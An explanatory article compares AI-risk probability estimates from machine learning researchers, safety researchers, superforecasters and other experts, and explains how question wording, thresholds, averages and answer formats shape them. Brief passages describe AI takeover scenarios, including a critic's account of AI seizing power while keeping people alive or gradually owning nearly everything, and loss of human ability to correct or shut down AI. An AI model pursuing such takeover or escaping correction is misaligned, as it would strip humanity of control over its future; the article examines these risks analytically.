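# How AI risk estimates differ between expert communities, and how to combine them

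## The groups who estimate AI risk and the numbers they give

An estimate of AI risk is the probability someone assigns to a disaster caused by artificial intelligence, such as the death of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The communities that make these estimates include researchers who build AI systems, researchers who try to make those systems safe, forecasters with a good record on other subjects, and economists and other scientists. Their estimates often differ by a factor of ten and sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred.

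In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A few months earlier, a large panel of experts had answered a similar question for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 2%. The question defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is less severe than extinction, and it covered more than twice as much time. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate must therefore give the panel's event a probability above 10%, at least five times the panel's median.

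### Who makes the estimates

Machine learning researchers publish on AI systems or build them, whatever they think about risk. They know how training works and where current systems fail. Whether a far more capable system would escape human control is a different subject, and many of them have spent little time on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least worried. (Reading about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may do the reading.)

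AI safety researchers work mainly on preventing harm from advanced AI, for instance by finding ways to detect when a system deceives its overseers. They can claim to have thought about the risk longest, but there is reason for some caution about their estimates, since few people take up this work without already believing the danger is serious.

Superforecasters are generalists who need no special knowledge of AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, apply the word to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their records come from questions that resolved fairly soon. The superforecaster Dan Mayland describes their way of working in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional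 Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027, he first checked the question's fine print, then took the share at the end of 2024, 0.27%, and assumed that it would double every year. Three doublings give 2.2% for 2027, and three more give about 17% for 2030. He then imagined having been wrong in each direction and asked what would have caused it. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, and Mayland guessed that he had given more weight than the experts to regulation and physical obstacles. A method like this needs a series of past figures to extend, but for AI catastrophes every figure so far is zero, so doubling can't produce a useful estimate.

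Economists know how technologies spread and what earlier automation did to jobs and growth. Virologists know how hard it is to make a pathogen that kills on a large scale. Each domain expert has authority on one step in a sequence of events that ends in disaster, but little on the other steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which studies existential risk alongside economic growth, splits the overall probability into four components and offers only "rough numerical guesses" for them.

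These communities share members. Hubinger studies safety at a company that builds some of the most capable models, so he fits the first two descriptions. Academics also move into industry. Murphy and colleagues may find a panelist through university publications but count that person as an industry expert because he or she now works at an AI company. They divide their panel, LEAP, into computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. AI safety researchers have no category of their own and are spread across the four, so the panel's 2% already includes some of their answers.

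The closest count of them covers a broader group. Murphy and colleagues recorded which experts had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with directing resources to where they do the most good, and included everyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. This group made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who answered, while employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. When the researchers reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, the aggregate results on AI progress and adoption hardly changed. The imbalance was larger in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a reader comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting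 Existential Risks"*. Comparing the tournament's experts with its superforecasters therefore also means, in part, comparing people inside and outside one social movement.

### Odds, averages and scores

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Odds are most useful for low probabilities, where percentages make large differences look small. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These estimates are about 20 percentage points apart, but their odds, 1 to 4 and roughly 1 to 832, differ by a factor of about 208.

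The factor matters because, under Bayes' rule for revising probabilities, evidence multiplies the odds. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence 208 times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one. The difference in percentage points doesn't show how strong the evidence must be. A one-point increase from 0.12% multiplies the odds by more than nine, while the same increase from 20% raises them by about 6%.

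The median and the mean can give very different, equally accurate summaries of a group's estimates. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%, but the mean is 19.6%, almost all of it from one person. Answers about AI risk are skewed in the same way. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The lower half of the respondents cannot average more than 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27%.

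Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. It is easy to be well calibrated without making useful forecasts. Where it rains on 30% of days, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take a coat.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average, over many questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, which is why Murphy and colleagues use scoring rules with this property to award their accuracy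 prizes.

### Which disaster

Much of the public debate uses the term p(doom), an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes a disaster on the largest scale. The term doesn't specify the event or the date. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The meaning of a single estimate can also change when others repeat it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute presented the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

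Extinction means that every human dies. An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused event in which at least 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a threshold of more than 10% for its panel. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent, unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects, though studies differ on what qualifies. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down, which could happen without mass death.

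Extinction caused by AI would also be an existential catastrophe and, unless it happened very slowly, an AI catastrophe, so a consistent person cannot give extinction a higher probability than either of the other two. Existential catastrophe and AI catastrophe overlap, but neither category contains the other. An AI-designed virus that killed one person in five would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if the world then recovered. If machines permanently held power over a living and well-fed humanity, many people would call that existential even though nobody had died.

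Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, distinguishes between people losing control of AI and people dying as a result. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend.) He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without more robust alignment. If that happens, "most people could die", he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. A single p(doom) would obscure the difference between the outcome he expects and the one he considers possible.

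Survey designers have learned to ask about these outcomes separately. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team used separate sets of questions for extinction and catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

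Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The panel whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 2% also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the same date. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap between 2% and 62% comes from the difference in events, not from disagreement between people. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to have "catastrophic outcomes" if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. In that study, a catastrophe means at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A threshold of a tenth of humanity would be about 800 million deaths.

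### A forecast of something that has never happened

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability, for which there is no historical record and no standard method of calculation. It measures how strongly a person believes that an AI catastrophe will happen. An insurer who predicts that one driver in twenty will crash this year can check the prediction by counting crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. For ordinary events, a subjective probability can be interpreted as the price at which the person would consider a bet fair. That interpretation doesn't work in practice for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on the bet.

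Waiting for the outcome would do little to show which forecaster judged the risk better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, another gives 2%, and none occurs. Their Brier scores on the question would be 0.01 and 0.0004. The second forecaster has the better score, since lower is better, but a true 10% risk also passes without a catastrophe nine times out of ten, so the result is weak evidence that the second forecaster's estimate was more accurate. Repeated trials would separate the two estimates, but this question will have only one. In thirty independent trials, a 10% risk would produce no catastrophes about 4% of the time, and a 2% risk about 55% of the time.

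Some of the people who give these estimates acknowledge their limits. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%. According to Scribner, he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

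The figures can still be useful. A government that believed 10% would have reason to act very differently from one that believed 0.1%, and giving a number rather than saying "unlikely" lets others check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Researchers can also check the figures indirectly. Murphy and colleagues ask their panel some questions that resolve within months and others that resolve decades later, to see whether the people who do well on the short-term questions hold a distinctive view on the long-term ones. It is uncertain whether skill at the first kind carries over to the second.

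How much of the difference between the groups comes from the wording of questions and the selection of respondents, and how much is real disagreement about AI? And what should someone who belongs to none of these groups believe, given that nobody can check the accuracy of the estimates before they matter?

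## How the wording of a question changes the estimate

Two groups can report very different probabilities without disagreeing if they answered different questions. The University of Queensland's announcement about "catastrophic outcomes" from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk was based on a study published in June 2026. The study's highest estimate for a single kind of risk was 21.5% by 2030. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Differences between the questions could account for most of that gap.

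### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The researchers found participants through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited directly or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. The full group of 272 came from 37 countries. According to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the group included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk specialists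 at large companies. Only nine participants reported working at a frontier AI company.

Experts rated only the kinds of risk they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw the group's ratings and comments and could change their answers, and 214 finished all three rounds.

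A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state each counted as catastrophic. The highest average estimate, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, hack computers or help design weapons. Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, and concentration of power was at 18.0%. Even false information, which covers errors AI systems spread inadvertently, averaged 12.8%.

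### From 21.5% to 0.35%

The tournament forecasters estimated the chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die. Even the highest of their forecasts, 0.35%, is about a sixtieth of 21.5%.

The most obvious difference is the number of deaths, but an outcome could reach the top of the Delphi scale without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Five years at that rate would total about $100 billion in one country without any single disaster, though AI plays a part in only some of this crime. At least one participant in the Delphi study did think in running totals, writing that losses from discriminatory AI would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some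 risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel gives a rough idea of how much the threshold matters, because the same people answered a lenient question and a strict one. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event causing about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by that year. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the panel's median was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The threshold therefore changed this panel's estimates by a factor of roughly 15 to 200, a range that includes the sixtyfold gap.

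The questions also differ in the role AI must play. The panel considered catastrophes directly caused by AI, while some of the Delphi study's 24 risks are background conditions. For example, "competitive dynamics", at 16.6%, describes companies or states racing to deploy AI, which would cause harm indirectly, such as through an unsafe system. A single engineered virus could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

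This overlap makes it impossible to combine the figures for the 18 risks that reached 10%. If the risks were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the experts were mostly imagining the same few disasters under different headings, the chance could be little more than the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer one. A reader of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the team's online summary, asked how much the estimates would change if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. If they barely changed, AI might have become associated with harms that would have happened anyway. The study can't settle this because its experts did not estimate the same harms in a world without AI.

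For the Delphi figures, the experts also assumed that governments and companies would take no additional measures against AI risk. When they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures instead, their average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. People can easily leave out conditions like this when they repeat a number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median estimate of 70% among 89 attendees after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The question was about extinction or severe disempowerment from *unimpeded* AI development, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the danger.

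Saeri and colleagues report means, while tournament results are usually medians. Among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median. The ratio may be similar for the Delphi experts, since they disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe. The answer format may have raised the figures further, because someone with no opinion who spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than their peers, especially about the risks they specialise in.

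The same experts answered with and without mitigation, so its effect is known. For dangerous capabilities, it is a little less than a factor of two. Anyone could calculate the medians from the study's public data. But the effects of the intangible harms, the loose link to AI, the five-level scale and the choice of experts cannot yet be separated. That would require asking the Delphi experts about the death of a tenth of humanity, or giving the tournament forecasters the Delphi scale.

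Saeri and colleagues describe their results as within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, citing a question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is consistent with the view that the threshold of harm explains most of the difference between estimates. The study is reasonable evidence that AI specialists expect serious and expensive harm by 2030, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely they think AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.

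### Percentages and one-in-X answers

Changing only the answer format may have an even larger effect. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Williams, who co-wrote an account of the project, says they were largely from the UK and the US. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

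In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first showed them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for extinction was 750,000 times lower than the earlier 5%, or 1 in 20.

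These people most likely thought extinction was improbable and picked a number that felt small, so it is hard to treat either answer as what they really believed. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 feels small, but after a list that runs to 1 in 10 million, the odds have to be one in millions to feel as small.

The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Readers of the results suggested separating the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others everyday events as one-in-X odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a particular number on a die.

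It is unknown whether experts are this easily swayed. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had opinions on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and a thousandfold drop would make it about 1 in 33,000.

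Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, which is somewhat reassuring because it shows that answering in percentages did not stop them from giving tiny numbers. The evidence on the experts is less reassuring. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the experts' median was close to that. They may have anchored on those estimates, or they may have found the same arguments convincing. The institute later put better methods for eliciting low probabilities on its research agenda, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Until someone gives experts both formats, their median of 3% is better evidence that they take the risk seriously than that they think it is close to 3% rather than 0.3%.

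### Takeover without mass death

People who agree about what AI will do may still disagree about whether it counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned participants gave a median estimate of 20% for existential catastrophe, and its sceptical participants gave 0.12%. The institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant either annual world output below $1 trillion (about a hundredth of the 2022 level) or a population below one million, in either case starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years.

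One critic estimated that this definition would capture only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI takeover. An AI system that seized power would probably want a large economy, so output would rise. It might also keep some people alive, since a billionth of its resources could support a large population. In that case, AI could kill hundreds of millions of people and take permanent control of the world without meeting either test for collapse. The critic also described takeovers in which nobody dies. For example, AI systems might gain legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most private property and gradually come to own nearly everything.

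The critic counts all of these as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose its say over the long-term future. But the critic accepts that others may not find the peaceful versions so bad, since people alive at the time could still live full lives. Better forecasting can't resolve that disagreement because it is about values.

The institute's researchers replied that they had first wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether that had happened, and the concerned people who advised them thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The critic proposed testing for control by asking whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. The researchers thought this a promising start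 for future questions.

The gap between the two groups also depends on the outcome in question. On the strict definition, their odds differ by a factor of about 208. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, which is a factor of about 47 in odds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports medians of 40% and 30% for a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, which reduces the factor to about 1.6. That question covered a longer period as well as more kinds of harm, so it's unclear which change brought the groups' estimates closer.

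Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers, in several wordings, a question that includes severe disempowerment. A peaceful takeover could therefore count under their question but not under the collaboration's.

### A forecast of a vote

Sometimes a report describes a different question from the one the questionnaire asked. In its first report on its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would best match a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the questionnaire had asked what percentage of the panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the mismatch, and the pseudonymous critic titotal showed why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the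 LEAP survey*.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability of 23%. The expert also thinks that "rapid" would be the panel's most common answer 90% of the time if progress had been rapid, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. The chance that "rapid" wins the vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above 23%. The institute asked for a third quantity, the share of votes. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to judge it to be rapid, could have answered 23%.

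A superforecaster later admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. If so, the 23% mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can convert it into a probability of rapid progress.

The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists expected to say "rapid". Ezra Karger defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute will be able to count the votes and score the forecasts. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and asking about the vote separately.

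The error matters for risk estimates because the institute later made its catastrophe forecasts conditional on these scenarios. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Combining the two into one estimate requires the probability of each scenario, and the 23% can't be used as one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the panel has since forecast when a "rapid AI progress" scenario will arrive, which is closer to the probability required.

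### Comparing two estimates

Before treating a difference between two estimates as a disagreement, it is worth checking five things:

1. **Outcome:** How many people must die, can financial or political harm qualify instead, and how directly must AI be the cause?
2. **Date:** Do both estimates cover the same period?
3. **Conditions:** Does either assume rapid progress, or that nobody takes further safety measures?
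4. **Statistic:** Is each figure a mean, a median or one person's answer, and is it a probability or a predicted share of votes?
5. **Format:** Did people write a percentage, fill in "1 in X" or divide points among categories, and which examples did they see first?

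## Estimates by machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers

Most statements about how much danger AI researchers see in AI are based on a series of surveys that Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace and her colleagues ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. In every edition with published results, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or 10%.

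### Who answered, and what they answered

In 2016 the team wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 people (21%) replied. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, expanded the survey to six venues and received replies from 2,778 people. A longer journal version under the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), reports 18,459 working email addresses, which makes the response rate 15%. Respondents could claim $50, and the invitation didn't mention risk.

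Nearly all of the respondents answered two questions about disaster. One told them to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asked directly for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Each person saw one of three versions of it, at random:

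- the probability that future AI advances cause this, with no date;
- the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes this, with no date;
- the probability that future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years (new in 2023).

In 2023 the undated version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and 47% of people gave at least 10%. The 100-year version had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, and 41% gave at least 10%. The version about control had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, and 51% gave at least 10%. On the five-outcome question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% gave at least 10%.

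Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher median and mean probability. The two groups were large and random, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide between their means less than 1% of the time. Perhaps the mention of control gave people a concrete story to imagine, which made extinction feel more likely.

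There is a larger inconsistency among the same researchers' answers. Their overall mean was about 16.6% across the three versions of the direct question, but they gave "extremely bad" only 9% on the five-outcome question. The second figure should be higher than the first, because almost anyone would count extinction or permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, and because the five-outcome question assumes that the powerful machines exist. The format is the most likely explanation, because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes have to assign some of it to the good ones. Saeri and colleagues' five-level scale may have inflated their figures for catastrophe, but a similar format was associated with lower answers among AI researchers.

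The deadline made little difference, as the mean estimate for the next 100 years was 89% of the mean with no deadline. Either the respondents think nearly all of the danger falls within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

### Why the mean is about three times the median

News reports often give the 2023 result as "14%" or "5%". Both figures can come from the 100-year version, where the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

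As with the undated version, high answers pull the mean up. One answer of 95% and 18 answers of 0% have a mean of 5%, and a quarter of the respondents gave about 20% or more. If, for example, the lower half averaged 2% and the next quarter averaged 10%, the top quarter must have averaged about 44% to produce a mean of 14.4%.

The typical AI researcher therefore does not put the risk at 14%. The 5% figure is not a consensus either, since about two in five researchers gave a figure of at least 10%.

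### What the 5% refers to

Critics have objected to both the question and the way people repeat the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about "extinction" and severe disempowerment at all. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. A headline that says researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore probably overstates what they meant, though nobody has measured by how much.

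Grace is more skeptical that "5%" might really mean one in a million, as the experiment with one-in-X answers could suggest. She argues that someone with a tiny probability in mind who felt obliged to enter a whole number would pick 0 or 1, not 5. This rules out rounding, but some people may still use 5% to mean "unlikely". Her better evidence is that many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, which are hard to see as clumsy attempts to write a tiny number.

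### An old survey that is still the benchmark

The 2023 answers are three years old, but the earlier results give some reason to doubt that researchers have become more worried as AI improved. Between 2022 and 2023, the year ChatGPT became famous, respondents came to expect powerful AI sooner without rating it as more dangerous. The date by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment did not change, and their mean estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The wider choice of venues in 2023 doesn't seem to explain this, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had published at the original two conferences held much the same views as the other respondents.

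*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a lower figure from a 2019 survey by a different team. The team contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 524 took part. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. Wording is unlikely to explain the drop from 5%, because the survey used the same five outcomes as Grace's. But with medians this low, a modest change in who replies can move the result by a few points.

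The 2024 edition should show what has happened since, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still listed its results as "coming soon". The 2023 survey remains the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers with those of the 1,321 researchers who saw the undated version of the question in 2023. The models' 10% is more a curiosity than a new estimate, because the models learned from text that people wrote, quite possibly including articles about these surveys, and so aren't an independent check on the researchers.

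In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London polled 4,260 AI researchers in the largest survey since 2023, but did not ask them for a probability. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" It described the answers in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and according to the subtitle, they are not.

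The London survey is compatible with Grace's results, because the same person could easily have given both sets of answers. In 2023, 68% of the AI authors thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserve, 86% said that the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A researcher who thinks about deepfakes every day and puts extinction at 5% would probably name deepfakes when asked for their biggest worry. The London survey is good evidence that extinction is not what most researchers worry about most, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

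The London team's survey also had a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts adds that the team chose its survey population by a method outsiders can't inspect and apparently discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs the rival survey, so it has an interest in the comparison.

### Companies, countries and subfields

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts reports a median estimate for extinction or disempowerment of at least 5% among both academics and people who work in industry, and among those who took their first degree in the United States, Europe or Asia. The result therefore did not come from only one country or one kind of employer. The groups could still differ above 5%, and people who studied in Asia had a higher median than the rest. They also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner.

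Comparing researchers by where they took their first degree is not a comparison of American and Chinese laboratories, because a first degree is a poor guide to where someone works now. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in the two countries about which risks they see and how to deal with them. It predicts that the answers would be contradictory, with no clear majority, but that there might be some unexpected agreement between the two countries. Evidence on company researchers is also thin. The Delphi study included nine employees of frontier AI companies, too few to compare with its other 263 participants.

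The closest evidence on subfields is a 2022 survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, of people who publish on computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. We can't tell from this figure whether language researchers are more or less worried than the rest of the field, because only about 5% of the target population took part and "plausible" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another.

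### AI safety researchers

Published AI researchers mostly accept that safety researchers work on a real problem. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked them about the worry that an advanced AI system will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Of those who responded, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Safety researchers presumably disagree, and they also give higher risk estimates.

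The best-known survey of AI safety researchers is small and old. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included staff of his own institute, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. Forty-four (38%) replied.

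Both questions concerned the chance that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been. Bensinger asked how likely this was to happen because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety, and the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He also asked how likely it was to happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. The two sets of answers are consistent, since AI systems might go wrong even after a great deal of research. Individual answers ranged from around 1% or less to more than 90%, so the specialists disagreed among themselves at least as much as the typical specialist disagreed with the typical AI author.

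Bensinger's 30% and Grace's 5% come from questions too different to show that safety researchers see six times as much risk. A future in which people live comfortably but achieve only a small part of what they could have would count under Bensinger's question, but not under Grace's, which covers extinction or severe disempowerment. Grace's version about losing control is the closest match to Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what people intended. Both concern AI that escapes human intentions, and neither gives a date. Their medians are 10% and 30%, which differ by a factor of about four in odds, and Bensinger's broader outcome must account for some of that difference.

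A fair comparison requires both groups to answer the same question. The 2022 forecasting tournament comes close to this, because all participants estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk (uncertainty range 1.9% to 14%) and 3% for the AI experts (0.49% to 10%), so the ranges overlap from 1.9% to 10%. But specialists in existential risk are not all AI safety researchers, and a tournament on existential risk may have attracted AI experts who already took the subject seriously. The result suggests that when both groups answer the same question, the gap is much smaller than the headline numbers imply, but a sample of 15 risk specialists is too small to show that it disappears.

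### Wanting a slowdown is not a probability

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Opinion was more evenly divided in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

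Researchers may well have become more supportive of slowing down, but the two results don't measure that change. A researcher who wanted the few most powerful systems delayed but faster progress in the rest of AI would count as supporting a slowdown in 2026 and a speedup in 2023.

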